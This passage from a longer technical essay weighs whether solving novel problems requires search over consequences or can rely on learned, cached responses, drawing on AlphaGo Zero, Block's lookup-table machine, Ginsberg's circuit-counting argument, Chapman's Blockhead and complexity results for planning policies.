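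Another suggestion in the same discussion comes closer to showing how learned responses alone might handle a long task. In it, an AI works on a six-month project, and during training a human reviews its work an hour at a time, rating each action by how well it seems to serve the final objective. The reviewer looks ahead, and the AI could learn to take the actions the reviewer would approve. The commenter thought it unclear how much this would reduce performance. The reduction would presumably be largest on novel projects, where the reviewer has little idea which actions are promising.

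### Rules for choosing the next thought

The main objection to this view is that learned rules can combine into search, because a rule can trigger a thought as easily as a movement. A few years later, the baby from the juice example might have several mental habits. When she wants juice and can't see any, she thinks of a place where it might be and pictures going there. If the picture includes juice, she goes, and otherwise she thinks of somewhere else. Past rewards could have strengthened each of these habits separately, as shard theory describes, but together they amount to search over consequences. A critic can say that any set of rules rich enough to solve novel problems will end up containing something similar.

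Supporters of the view can accept much of this. An early paper by Chapman and Agre argues that abstract reasoning develops late because it is "emergent from, or parasitic upon, concrete activity". (Chapman has put the paper on his website Meaningness with a note about his "intense mixed feelings".) On their account, people do reason, but they build their reasoning out of routines they already have. A solver that works this way should search well in settings like those where its habits of thought formed, and poorly elsewhere. A general-purpose search procedure, by contrast, would work equally well in any setting for which it had an accurate world model and a good way of proposing candidates.

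This reply explains where search comes from and how unevenly it might work, but anyone who gives it accepts that the solver searches. Chess networks that play without a search program may be a counterexample to the claim that hard, unfamiliar problems require search, provided that they don't look ahead inside a single forward pass. Pengi is a clearer case of a system without search, but Agre and Chapman thought that if the game Pengo became harder, Pengi might sometimes have to consult a plan for a tricky situation, perhaps one written in ordinary language. Somebody would first have to work out that plan.

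## The case that search and learned responses work together

Many researchers expect hard problems in general to call for both stored rules and planning, as Agre and Chapman suspected a harder version of Pengo would. A solver can't search a large space without some sense of where to look, and that sense is rarely reliable enough to act on without checking it.

### Where heuristics come from

John Wentworth thinks many people who doubt search wrongly picture it as producing whole plans almost at random and throwing out the bad ones. In *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022), he describes a busy person who plans a grocery trip while hardly considering a complete plan at any point. There are a dozen shops around town, so she can choose one later. Her free time is scarce, so she checks her calendar first. Frozen food has to go straight home, so she picks a slot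 near the end of the day, and then the shop closest to wherever she will be.

Wentworth calls her method *problem relaxation*. The solver ignores most of the constraints, solves the easier problem that remains, and uses the answer as a guide while putting the constraints back. In a maze, for example, the solver can ignore the walls. The shortest route from any point to the exit is then a straight line, and its length gives a rough idea of which corridors to try first.

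A*, a standard route-finding algorithm, can use this distance as its heuristic. Suppose one corridor has taken the solver 10 metres to a junction 15 metres from the exit in a straight line, and another has taken it 4 metres to a junction 30 metres away. Walls can only lengthen a route, so any route through the first corridor must be at least 25 metres long, and any route through the second at least 34. The solver therefore explores the first. If it finds a complete route of 32 metres there, it can drop the second corridor without exploring it further. A dead end beside the exit will waste some time, but the solver won't reach a wrong answer, because it still checks the real walls.

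Wentworth argues that relaxation is a general way to make heuristics, including for tasks such as moderating an online debate, where a familiar heuristic like straight-line distance is useless. He adds that heuristics tend to depend more on the solver's surroundings than on its goal, so the same heuristic can often serve different goals. Straight-line distance helps with most pairs of towns on a road map, and someone short of time can start with the calendar whether she is planning a meeting or a holiday.

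This partly explains how a solver could get good candidates for an unfamiliar problem, since it needs to know the constraints but not any solutions. It also has to know which constraints to drop. In a comment on Wentworth's post, Leon Lang doubted that "relax the problem" is a clear instruction without some prior sense of how problems divide up. People stuck on the paper puzzle, for example, can't deliberately drop an assumption about holes if they haven't noticed they're making it.

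Lang also pointed out that trial and error comes back at a lower level, since a program that lists the shops open at six has to go through a database of shops. Wentworth replied that trial and error works well enough on small problems, and that most of the skill lies in breaking a big problem into small ones. For example, a route from Los Angeles to Seattle can be split into a route to Sacramento and a route from there to Seattle, and the same procedure can find both. He thinks this is a reason to expect training to favour a search procedure that accepts any goal, because the solver can call it again for each part. Ivan Vendrov, who had argued that training doesn't select for internal search, wrote that the point about heuristics had moved him substantially towards expecting it. He still rejected the argument from compression. He reasoned that if training strongly favoured compact algorithms,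 engineers should be able to shrink a model like GPT-3 ten- or a hundredfold, but they managed about twofold before performance fell sharply.

Wentworth uses "search" more broadly than this report does. He counts any process that can produce plans that solve a wide range of problems, however it works inside. Oliver Sourbut objected that this seems to include formulas that compute the best answer directly. He prefers to reserve the word for processes that weigh proposals, though he adds that a practised solver may need only one proposal, recalling a method, checking that it suits the case, and applying it. Search over consequences is then nearly the same as using a cached response.

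### What a shortlist saves and what it loses

Practice can also teach a solver which options are worth searching. A solver with 30 options at each of 6 steps faces 30^6, or 729 million, possible sequences. If a learned policy keeps only the 3 most promising options at each step, 3^6 = 729 sequences remain. That is one in a million of the original sequences, few enough for the solver to predict where each would lead.

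If the right option at any step is not among the three the policy keeps, the solution is not among the 729 sequences, and searching them cannot find it. Suppose that only one sequence works and that the policy has a 90% chance of keeping the right option at each step, independently. The solution is then among the 729 sequences 53% of the time. At 99% per step, the figure is 94%, and at 50% it is less than 2%. One would expect the policy to be least reliable on novel problems. Keeping ten options per step instead of three makes the policy less likely to exclude the solution, but leaves a million sequences to check.

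Searching through more proposals is also an inefficient substitute for making better ones. Suppose the quality of a policy's proposals follows a bell curve and the solver can judge them perfectly. The best of 100 proposals will be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and the best of a million about 4.9. A policy whose average proposal is 2.4 standard deviations better would do as well with 100 proposals as the original policy does with a million.

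### How AlphaZero's search trains its policy

We have so far taken the policy as given, but in DeepMind's game-playing programs, search helps to produce it. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues described the method for AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go from the rules alone, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017). *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) extended the method to chess and shogi under the name AlphaZero. AlphaGo Zero's training repeats the following cycle.

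1. A neural network, which starts with random weights, takes in a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win.
2. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations. Each one starts from the current position and follows moves that have looked good so far, or that the network favours and the search has rarely tried, until it reaches a position the search has not yet examined. The network evaluates that position, and the program updates the average value of every move that led there.
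3. The program turns the number of visits each move received into a new set of probabilities and picks its move from them. These usually favour much stronger moves than the network's own probabilities do.
4. When the game ends, the program scores it by the rules.
5. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the search's, and its estimates closer to the actual result. The improved network then guides the next round of searches.

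Training does this by reducing the quantity

(z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖².

The first term penalises the gap between the network's estimate v and the result z, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The second penalises move probabilities p that differ from the search's probabilities π, and the third penalises large weights θ.

Suppose the network gives a move a 5% probability, but the search finds that it leads to good positions and uses 40% of its simulations on it. Training then moves the 5% towards 40%. When a similar position comes up again, the search starts with that move and can use more of its simulations to examine what follows. This is repeated amortisation, and each round improves the next search. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) presents the general method as Expert Iteration, with the search as the expert and the network as its apprentice. The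 two have complementary weaknesses. According to *Policy Gradient Search* (2019), a search finds strong actions from one position but learns nothing that carries over to others, whereas a network can generalise.

The cycle works so well in Go partly because the simulations follow the exact rules and every game has a definite result. A solver that ran the same cycle with a poor world model could learn that model's errors.

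AlphaGo Zero's policy leaves every move available to the search instead of cutting the list to three, but the search can still miss the right move if the network gives it a very low probability. Each move gets a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the network's probability for the move and N is the number of times the search has tried it. If two moves look equally good so far, and the network gave one 50% and the other 0.1%, the search first tries the second after about 500 simulations of the first. If the second move's probability were 0.01%, this would take about 5,000 simulations, so a search of 1,600 that followed this rule alone would never try it unless the favoured move began to look worse.

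### AlphaGo Zero with its search switched off

Silver and colleagues also measured how well the network played alone, choosing the move to which it assigned the highest probability. They gave the programs five seconds a move and used the Elo scale, on which a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.

| Player | Search program | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Yes | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 | Yes | 3,739 |
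| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | No | 3,055 |

Switching off the search lowered the program's rating by 2,130 Elo points. By the usual Elo formula, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program, though no match could confirm that figure. But the network was only 89 points below AlphaGo Fan, which did search, so it should have won more than a third of the games between them.

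The researchers also trained four different networks on the same games and ran each with AlphaGo Zero's search, so that only the network varied. A newer network design added over 600 points, and using one network to predict both moves and winners, instead of two separate networks, added around 600 more. Together, these changes to the network added more than half as many points as the search did.

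These 2017 figures are for one network, which was trained to guide a search rather than to play without one. Networks trained to imitate a chess engine are better evidence of how far play without a search program can go. The ratings also average over all the positions in a game, so we can't tell from them whether search mattered more in unfamiliar ones. They don't separate learning from search either, because the network learned by copying the search's choices and might look ahead somewhat within a forward pass.

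Human beginners learn early about ladders, forced capturing sequences that can run across the whole board. AlphaGo Zero mastered them surprisingly late in training, after many subtler ideas, which may suggest what is hard to amortise. A person can follow a ladder move by move to see how it ends, but perhaps ladders are difficult to judge from the look of the position because a single distant stone may decide the outcome. Silver and colleagues report the delay without explaining it.

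### Planning in some tasks and not in others

AlphaGo Zero searches before every move, but a system with many tasks might plan in some and follow rules in others. Jeremy Gillen and Matt MacDermott debate how far this can go in *Context-dependent consequentialism*. Gillen describes a spectrum from repeating a memorised sequence of actions to working out each action as it is needed. MacDermott answers that "there doesn't need to be a single dial of consequentialism". A system could choose its chess moves by explicit look-ahead and its jokes by repeating ones it has heard, without considering how people will react. If he is right, how much a system plans can only be stated for a particular task. Neuroscientists have a related idea, that the brain arbitrates between planning and habit.

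MacDermott also distinguishes how much a system knows from how much of that knowledge it can use in planning. He mentions the "reversal curse", in which a language model can name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but can't name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. A planner built on such a model could use the fact in only one direction.

Gillen agrees about less capable systems but expects the unevenness to fade. Research constantly exposes gaps in the solver's knowledge, so a capable researcher must have learned a general routine for noticing a gap, filling it and using the result in its plans. Having practised this in thousands of settings, it should be able to do it in most others. MacDermott thinks systems become more capable largely by amortising more. He imagines two chess programs that run the same kind of tree search, one with a few hand-written rules for judging positions and the other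 with excellent learned judgements. The second plays much better without searching more, and the comparison of AlphaGo Zero's networks supports his view for Go. Gillen accepts that storing plans is very useful, but says it helps least when an obstacle is new, because the solver also has trouble telling which stored plans no longer apply.

They disagree about shortlists too. Later in the dialogue, MacDermott imagines training a model never to use the letter "g" in its written reasoning. He expects it would become less likely to try methods with names like "graph aggregation", but would judge the methods it did consider much as before. Gillen replies that if a problem had only one solution, training for success would push the model to find it anyway. He adds that a solver that had worked on a problem for months might notice that it rarely had certain kinds of idea, and deliberately try to have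 more of them. Such a solver would be searching for better ways to generate options, and could recover one that the policy had left out. Both men are predicting how future systems would behave, and Gillen stresses that he is very uncertain about their internals.

### What the mixed view concedes

On the mixed view, defenders of search are right that a solver facing an unfamiliar problem can't trust its first idea and has to check where its options lead. But the solver doesn't have to search every time, and search doesn't have to provide most of the information needed to find the solution. In the example with 729 million sequences, picking out the right one takes about 29 bits. The policy provides 20 of them and the search only 9 or 10.

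Supporters of learned responses can count that figure in their favor. Supporters of the mixed view also accept that in familiar cases the shortlist may shrink to a single option, leaving nothing to compare. But they deny that the shortlist will stay that good when the problem is new.

A critic can fairly complain that this position rules out very little, since it claims that every solver of hard problems mixes search and learned responses somewhere, to some degree. If a network turns out to look ahead, supporters can cite that as the search part of the mixture. If it doesn't, they can say that the search took place during training, or that the problem wasn't really novel.

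The mixed view is testable only if its supporters predict how the mixture changes, for example that search matters more as problems become less familiar. They could also predict that further search should help when the solver has misjudged the right option on its shortlist, but that only a different shortlist should help when that option is missing. Nathan Helm-Burger, another commenter on Wentworth's post, suggested testing whether a system can make new heuristics for a task or only reuse a few old ones. A system that solved hard, novel problems without searching at runtime would count against both the mixed view and the claim that search is necessary in practice.

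## Whether stored responses could cover unseen problems

The simplest system that could solve unfamiliar problems without searching is a table with a response to everything that might happen. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined one that holds typed conversations. Programmers write down every conversation that fits into an hour in which the second party replies sensibly. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. After the judge's reply, it looks for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on until the hour is up.

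The list of stored responses is finite because a person can type only so much in an hour, so the machine is logically possible. Block thought a robot could work the same way. If its eyes deliver pictures made of black and white dots, only finitely many sequences of pictures can arrive in a given time, and the programmers could store an action for each. The robot would handle every problem as well as a person does without predicting anything. Defenders of search can reply that no problem is novel to a machine that already holds every answer, but this reply makes their claim true by definition.

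Block wanted to show that sensible behaviour isn't enough for intelligence. He wrote that his machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", since a programmer had already thought of every clever thing it printed. The programmers did whatever searching the judge's questions called for when they wrote the list, which makes the machine the most extreme case of amortisation.

### How big the table would be

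In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013) calls Block's machine the "Humongous-Table Program". He lets the judge type up to 500 characters at a time for an hour, and says the numbers involved are of the order of 10^100 and up. Even for a single full-length message, there are about 2^500, or 10^150, possibilities if English carries about one bit of information per character, a conservative estimate.

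Stuart Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculated how long a spoken conversation a table of stored responses could cover. At 200 words a minute and five bits a word, a speaker produces about 17 bits a second, so every second multiplies the number of possible conversations by about 100,000. An hour of speech could go 2^60,000 ways, a number with about 18,000 digits. Shieber first allowed a store as big as the universe, with one bit in every Planck volume, a unit of space far smaller than an atom. It could cover 37 seconds of conversation, and a universe ten times as wide would add just over half a second. Signals also need time to cross the store, which reduces the limit to 27 seconds. A store one mile in radius that held a terabit per cubic centimetre could cover 5.6 seconds.

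So the table is logically possible but physically impossible. But Shieber's limits apply only to a machine that stores each conversation separately. A human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and can hold an hour's conversation, so something far smaller than the table can also reply sensibly. McDermott argues that if scientists had a program that modelled a human mind, they could in principle convert it into the table automatically, without anyone having to imagine the conversations. The program might fit on a computer, even though a table giving the same replies wouldn't fit in the universe. The size of the table therefore doesn't show how small a system with the same responses could be.

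### Ginsberg's count

Descartes gave an early version of the size argument, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *turing test*. He supposed that a machine needs a particular arrangement of its parts for each action, and thought it "for all practical purposes impossible" to fit in enough arrangements for all the contingencies of life. Matthew Ginsberg's *Universal Planning* (1989) made a similar argument with numbers. It criticized the AI researcher Marcel Schoppers's idea of a "universal plan", a policy that settles in advance what a robot should do in every situation, so that the robot only has to sense and act. Ginsberg asked whether anyone could give a robot the whole policy explicitly, instead of a planner that works out each action when the robot needs it.

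Suppose a robot has n yes-or-no sensors, and every combination of readings is a possible situation, for 2^n situations in total. In the simplest case the robot has one action, which it either takes or doesn't, so a policy is a list of 2^n yes-or-no choices, one per situation, and there are 2^(2^n) such lists. Two sensors allow 16 policies and three allow 256. With twenty sensors, the number of policies has more than 315,000 digits.

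Ginsberg then counted the circuits that could carry out these policies. A circuit consists of g gates, each with two inputs and one output. A gate can be any of 16 types, since it has to give a yes or a no for each of four combinations of inputs. Each gate's two inputs, and the one wire that triggers the action, can come from any of the g gates or n sensors. There are therefore at most

16^g × (g + n)^(2g+1)

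circuits. Each circuit carries out only one policy, so there can't be a circuit for every policy unless this number is at least 2^(2^n). Taking logarithms to base 2, that means

4g + (2g + 1) log₂(g + n) ≥ 2^n.

Solving for g gives these sizes:

| Sensors | Situations | Gates needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | about 1 million | about 31,000 |
| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | about 15 billion |
| 100 | about 10^30 | about 7 × 10^27 |

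Each extra sensor nearly doubles the size of the circuit needed. Using a slightly smaller circuit hardly helps, because with twenty sensors, circuits of 30,000 gates can implement fewer than one in 10^10,000 of the possible policies. Allowing less precise actions, such as moving the robot 1.5 inches instead of 1.6, doesn't help either, because the count already assumes the simplest possible decision, whether to act at all.

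This argument applies to the average policy, and Ginsberg accepted that useful policies might be exceptions. If one of the sensors reported "take action 1 now", for example, the circuit would need to compute almost nothing. He doubted that real tasks were that easy. In chess, moving one piece by one square can change which move is best. He also described someone trying to stack two blocks while a baby keeps moving the first one. After a couple of failures, the person might carry both blocks at once or shut the baby in the bathroom, and the choice might depend on where the baby is and whose baby it is. Ginsberg asked why anyone should believe that a compact policy could cover all these cases.

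Ginsberg also noticed that his argument might rule out planners as well as stored policies. A computer running a planning program is itself a collection of gates, so the count applies to it too. The same limit applies to software. There are at most 2^1,000,000 programs exactly a million bits long, and 2^1,048,576 policies for twenty sensors, so almost none of these policies can be implemented by a program of that length, even one that searches. Ginsberg answered that people do solve problems by "figuring out what to do", and that machines might copy them as long as the world behaves predictably. He called this argument delicate. If a predictable world lets a planner succeed despite the count, it might let a stored policy succeed as well.

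### A program that stacks blocks

*AI Magazine* published replies by Chapman and Schoppers in the same issue as Ginsberg's article (Vol. 10, No. 4, 1989). Chapman objected that Ginsberg had shown only that *arbitrary* functions need enormous circuits. By the same reasoning, vision would need a circuit exponential in the number of pixels and so would be impossible. Vision is possible because real scenes are highly structured, and Chapman expected the relation between what an agent perceives and what it should do to be highly structured too.

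Ginsberg had offered a test case, stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake". The blocks can be arranged in more than 9!, or 362,880, ways, and he thought that specifying an action for each was impractical. Chapman's block-stacking program, Blockhead, solves the more general problem of copying any stack it is shown. He demonstrated it with 45 blocks, which have 45!, or about 10^56, arrangements. Blockhead acts correctly in all of them, using a decision-making circuit with 152 gates.

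To copy a stack of blocks, Blockhead keeps track of a few places in the scene with *visual markers*, which are like fingers resting on a picture. Its circuit can move a marker up or down by one block, to the next object in some direction, to another marker's position, or to a block with a given letter.

1. It drops a marker on any block, moves it down to the table and back up one, then jumps it to the right until there is nothing further along. The marker is now at the bottom of the rightmost stack, which is the one to copy.
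2. It reads the letter there and drops a second marker on a block with the same letter that it can use.
3. It runs a third marker up from that block to the top of the pile. If other blocks are in the way, it puts them on the table one at a time.
4. It places the block on the new stack, moves the first marker up by one, and returns to step 2. When the first marker reaches empty space, the copy is finished.

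Blockhead never proposes a move, predicts the result and compares it with another. Like Pengi, it needs few rules because they refer to "the block I need" and never to a particular block. The markers also give it a little memory, so it can act differently in two scenes that look the same. Ginsberg's count leaves out memory because it includes only circuits that respond to current sensor readings. Chapman cites work by John Tsotsos showing that a small amount of memory can reduce the circuitry needed for vision from exponential to linear in the number of pixels.

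The figure of 152 gates somewhat understates the machinery Blockhead needs, because it excludes the visual system. That system does all the finding, and Chapman connected it directly to the program's data about the blocks so that it didn't have to interpret an image. Ginsberg had already criticized Nils Nilsson, another AI researcher, for solving a similar problem by inventing sensors that reported how much of the word was complete and which block to move first. The criticism applies less to Chapman, because markers would be useful for many tasks and only the ability to read letters was specific to this one.

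A more serious limitation is that stacking blocks is easy. Chapman called Blockhead a trivial program for a trivial problem. A block on the table can always be picked up again, so a move can't ruin the solver's chances several moves later, as it can in chess. And, as with Pengi, the programmer already knew what would work. Blockhead is good evidence that the number of possible situations is a poor measure of how much a solver must store, but much weaker evidence that hard, novel problems also have compact policies.

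### Plans as caches

Schoppers (1989), in *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches*, described universal plans as trading storage space for time. A robot that stores reactions to whole classes of situations takes longer to build and needs more storage, but it responds faster on average. He thought that storing every reaction and working out every reaction on the spot were both undesirable, and he argued for storing more than Ginsberg would.

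In his original article, Ginsberg said he wouldn't dispute that an agent could plan ahead for all the reasonably likely contingencies, or even the "vaguely likely ones". *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* (Ginsberg, 1989) distinguishes plans that specify an action for every situation from those that cover only some situations and mainly store the results of earlier planning. These partial plans fit easily into the mixed view, but they don't specify what the agent does when no stored plan applies, and Ginsberg suspected that most of the difficulty lay in those cases. Schoppers had shown that organising stored plans as a decision tree could make finding the right one about 30 percent faster, which Ginsberg considered a modest saving on the less demanding part of the job.

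Five years later, Schoppers (1994) pointed out in *Estimating Reaction Plan Size* that Ginsberg's count treated the sensors as independent, when in practice many combinations of readings can't occur. A block can't be on the table and on top of another block at once. If only w states of the world are possible, the average plan grows in proportion to w/log w. That is still far too fast for a world of N blocks, which has roughly N^N states. But Schoppers's own plans for stacking blocks grew only as N³. Going from 10 blocks to 20 raises the number of states from 10^10 to about 10^26, while the plan becomes about eight times as long.

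He traced the difference to variables, which let one rule apply to any block, much as Blockhead's markers do. His general estimate for plans with variables is

(w / log w)^(1/k), where k = log_p(p + (b − 1)v).

Here p is the number of conditions that must hold before an action, v is the number of those conditions that introduce a new variable, and b is the number of values each variable can take. If an action has two conditions, and one of them introduces a variable with seven possible values, then k is 3 and the plan grows only as the cube root of w/log w. Without variables, k is 1 and the plan's growth is not reduced.

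### A game with no known shortcut

Someone could also design a task for which stored rules are useless. SHA-256 is a function that turns any text into a string of 256 ones and zeros, called its hash. Changing one letter produces a completely different-looking hash, and nobody has found a quicker way to predict a hash than computing it. In one possible game, two players take turns adding an A or a B to the end of a string and then replacing the string with its hash. After ten turns, the first player wins if the string begins with a 1, and the second wins if it begins with a 0.

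If the game always starts from the same string, it has only 2^10 = 1,024 possible endings. A player could compute them all once and play from memory from then on. If the first player has a forced win, she needs to remember only 31 moves: one for her first turn, two for her second, and twice as many for each turn after that, up to sixteen for her fifth.

If the game starts from a random string of 256 bits, there are about 10^77 possible starts, each with its own 1,024 endings, which is too many to store in any table. Practice doesn't help, because two starts that differ by a single bit lead to unrelated endings. A player who wants to be sure of winning whenever a win is available has to compute where the moves lead before choosing. Search over consequences therefore looks necessary in practice for this game, though nobody has proved that SHA-256 has no shortcut.

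Ginsberg's formula gives more than 10^74 gates for a typical policy with 256 sensors, but perfect play in this game is not a typical policy and needs far fewer. A fixed circuit could contain the hash calculation 2,046 times, once for every string that could arise in the ten turns, along with some gates to work backwards from the endings. It would be big but buildable, and although it would answer in a single pass from input to output, it would still be searching. A compact circuit can contain a search, so the existence of a small policy for a problem doesn't show that the problem can be solved without searching.

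Counting thus proves that no compact system of any kind can handle a world without structure. It doesn't show whether the structure of a real problem allows a rule like Blockhead's or only a calculation like the hash player's. In *On the Size of Reactive Plans*, Jonsson and Backstrom observe that the papers by Ginsberg and Schoppers do not settle the matter formally. They then prove limits for particular planning problems instead of arbitrary functions.

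Most hard problems seem to have some of both kinds of structure. Ginsberg's block-stacker could be following a general rule, such as keeping away anyone who repeatedly undoes your work, which would apply equally well to a dog or a younger brother. With that rule, it could decide to put the baby in the bathroom without any planning. But it should still consider what a baby might do in there before shutting the door.

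## What theorems show about compact policies and world models

Ginsberg's count covered every possible policy, useful or not. In 1996 Jonsson and Backstrom studied one family of fairly simple planning problems. They proved that no small, fast policy can solve every solvable problem in the family, if a widely held belief about computation is correct.

### A panel of switches and lamps

Their problems are written in logical symbols but are easier to picture as a panel of switches and lamps. Each of n switches starts in the middle, and once the player pushes it up or down, it stays there. Each lamp has three conditions, such as "switch 4 is up", "switch 9 is down" and "switch 17 is down", and the player can turn it on once at least one of them holds. The panel has a lamp for every possible set of three conditions. Some lamps are on at the start, and the player has to turn on the rest.

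Fifty switches have 100 positions in total, which gives 100³, or a million, lamps. The switches can end in about 10¹⁵ different combinations. The player can't undo anything, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable, which never happens when stacking blocks.

The panel is another form of 3SAT, a standard problem in computer science. A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses, each with three conditions joined by "or". The problem is to decide whether some choice of true or false for each variable satisfies every clause. In the puzzle, the formula's variables are the switches and its clauses are the lamps that are off at the start. The player can win exactly when the formula has a solution. The same panel works for every formula with n variables, because only the starting pattern of lamps changes.

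Suppose someone had a small, fast policy that won every winnable game on the panel. Here "small" and "fast" mean that the policy's size and its time per move grow no faster than some fixed power of the panel's size. To test a formula, that person would set up the lamps and let the policy play. Each switch moves at most once and each lamp comes on at most once, so a game with 50 switches ends within about a million moves. The formula has a solution if all the lamps are on by then, and has none if the policy has given up. The policy would therefore solve 3SAT quickly, and with it every other problem in NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly.

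Most computer scientists doubt that such policies exist because of what they would imply for the *polynomial hierarchy*, a ladder of increasingly difficult yes-or-no questions. One question on the first rung is whether some setting of the switches allows every lamp to come on. One on the second rung is whether one player can set her switches so that every lamp can come on however an opponent sets his. Each further rung adds another "some" or "however", and researchers widely believe that each contains questions harder than any below it. Richard Karp and Richard Lipton proved in 1982 that small, fast methods for 3SAT would make the hierarchy *collapse*, meaning that every question on the higher rungs would belong on the second. Nobody has proved that this can't happen, so Jonsson and Backstrom's theorem is conditional.

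The theorem applies however the policy is found, even if someone spends unlimited effort preparing a separate one for each panel size. So if the hierarchy doesn't collapse, no amount of training can produce policies for this puzzle that stay small, fast and reliable as the panels get bigger.

### Giving up size or speed

The difficulty disappears if the policy can be either huge or slow. A huge table can hold the right move for every position. If the table is a decision tree that checks one switch or lamp at a time, finding the move for a 50-switch panel takes about a million checks. But the number of entries in this table has more than 300,000 digits.

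A small planner also works. It finds a shortest solution from the current position, makes only the first move, then plans again from the new position. The same program handles every panel and needs only a modest amount of memory, but it may take an extremely long time over each move. In general, a planner that starts afresh after every move has to look for shortest solutions. Otherwise, it might find a plan that begins by switching something on, then a different plan that begins by switching it off, and repeat this forever.

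This gives some support to defenders of search, since a compact solver can win every winnable game only if it computes for a long time as it plays. But the theorem applies equally to a small program that searches and has to answer quickly. It implies that the solver needs time but doesn't specify how the solver uses it. Jonsson and Backstrom also count some planners as small, fast policies. If a program can quickly find shortest solutions to some family of problems, they treat running it before every move as a policy.

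The theorem is also limited to the worst case. A policy that lost on a few awkward panels and won on all the others wouldn't contradict it, and real problems may rarely be awkward. Jonsson and Backstrom mention GSAT, a program that had performed well on 3SAT-style problems in experiments. It starts from a random setting of the variables and repeatedly flips the variable whose change leaves the most clauses satisfied. The theorem also describes only how size and time must grow, so it can't be used to calculate how large a policy for 50 switches must be.

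Bart Selman proved a related result in 1994 for Blocks World, the standard block-stacking problem. Under the same kind of assumption, there is a goal that no small, fast policy can always reach in the fewest possible moves. This fits with *Complexity Results for Blocks-World Planning* (Gupta and Nau, 1991), which showed that finding a shortest plan is NP-hard, or at least as hard as 3SAT, even when the goal fixes the position of every block. Finding some plan is easy, because one can put all the blocks on the table and then build the required stacks in at most two moves per block. Chapman's Blockhead could work with 152 gates partly because it didn't have to minimize moves. Whether a task has a compact policy can therefore depend on how good the solution has to be.

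### How much a solver has to protect

In *What Planning Problems Can A Relational Neural Network Solve?* (2023), Mao, Lozano-Pérez and colleagues looked for what makes some planning problems easier to handle with a compact policy than others. They reasoned backwards from the goal. For example, to clear block B when block A is on top of it, a robot has to clear A, empty its hand and then lift A off B. It can take these steps one at a time, but it mustn't undo earlier work. If it is still holding a block after clearing A, it can't empty its hand by putting that block back on A.

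Here the robot has to protect only one condition it has already achieved, that A is clear. Mao and colleagues call the largest number of such conditions that a solver has to protect at once the problem's *width*. Clearing one block has width one, however many blocks there are. A backward search can solve a problem of width k with N basic facts in roughly N^(k+1) steps. With a thousand facts, that is about a million steps for width one and about 10^18 for width five.

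They then worked out how large a neural network would need to be. Their results apply to *relational* networks, which represent objects and the relations between them and use the same weights however many objects there are. Transformers, the kind of network behind language models, are one example. A network's depth is its number of layers, and its breadth is the number of objects that it can relate to one another at once. The problems fall into three classes:

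| As the number of objects grows | Examples |
|---|---|
| Breadth and depth can stay fixed | Gripper, in which a robot carries balls between rooms |
| Breadth can stay fixed, but depth has to grow in their construction | Blocks World; Logistics, in which trucks travel between cities |
| Neither stays fixed in their construction | Sokoban |

A network needs extra layers for Blocks World because each layer works out one more link in a chain. If A is on B, the robot must clear A before it can clear B, and it must clear whatever is on A before that. The network has to follow this chain to the top of the pile to determine which block to lift. Taller piles have more links, but the rule for getting from one link to the next is always the same.

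Mao and colleagues trained networks on small problems and tested them on larger ones. In Logistics, a three-layer network succeeded every time with 10 cities but only 23% of the time with 50. A network whose depth increased with the number of cities, reaching 11 layers for 50, succeeded every time. In Blocks World, both kinds of network always cleared the target block, since even dropping blocks on the table at random eventually clears it. But with 50 blocks, the three-layer network took about 16 moves on average, while the deeper one took between three and four.

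In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a warehouse towards marked squares and can't pull them back. A box pushed into a corner stays there, and a box left in a corridor may block several others. The number of conditions the player has to protect therefore grows with the number of boxes, and Mao and colleagues suggest that a compact policy may not exist for this or other problems where space or another resource is scarce. They only say "may" because their theorems show how large a network would be sufficient, and someone could still find a smaller one by a different method. Joseph Culberson proved in 1997 that Sokoban is among the hardest problems solvable with a limited amount of memory, which is a separate reason to doubt that anyone will.

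Supporters of learned responses can point to the wide range of problems in the first two rows, but some of the networks that Mao and colleagues describe carry out a full backward search, with different layers handling different stages. Others use what they call a *rule selector*, which picks the next condition to achieve without trying alternatives, much as Blockhead does. The tests measured success and the number of moves, so we can't tell from them which method the trained networks learned.

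The other complication is that somebody has to find the rules first, as with Pengi and Blockhead. Mao and colleagues write that building a rule selector generally requires human knowledge or machine learning. Their examples also have only one goal condition. When a solver must satisfy several conditions in the fewest moves, it usually can't handle them one at a time, as Selman's result suggests.

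### Reading a world model off a policy

The theorems about size don't establish what a policy has to contain. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that a policy must contain accurate information about its environment if it succeeds at enough different goals. They present this as an answer to Brooks's "Intelligence without Representation".

The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always observes the current one. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of things to achieve in order, or a choice between several such sequences, and its *depth* n is the number of steps in the longest sequence. The agent's policy can depend on everything that has happened so far. It doesn't have to be perfect, but its probability of achieving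 a goal must be at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible policy. With δ = 0.2, for example, the agent must succeed at least 72% of the time on a goal that the best policy achieves 90% of the time.

The proof uses goals that force the agent to bet on what will happen. Imagine a robot and a door with a stiff handle, where pressing the handle opens the door with probability P. An experimenter gives the robot a goal it can achieve in either of two ways:

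- press a red button now, then try the handle 25 times and have the door open at most k times
- press a blue button now, then try the handle 25 times and have the door open more than k times.

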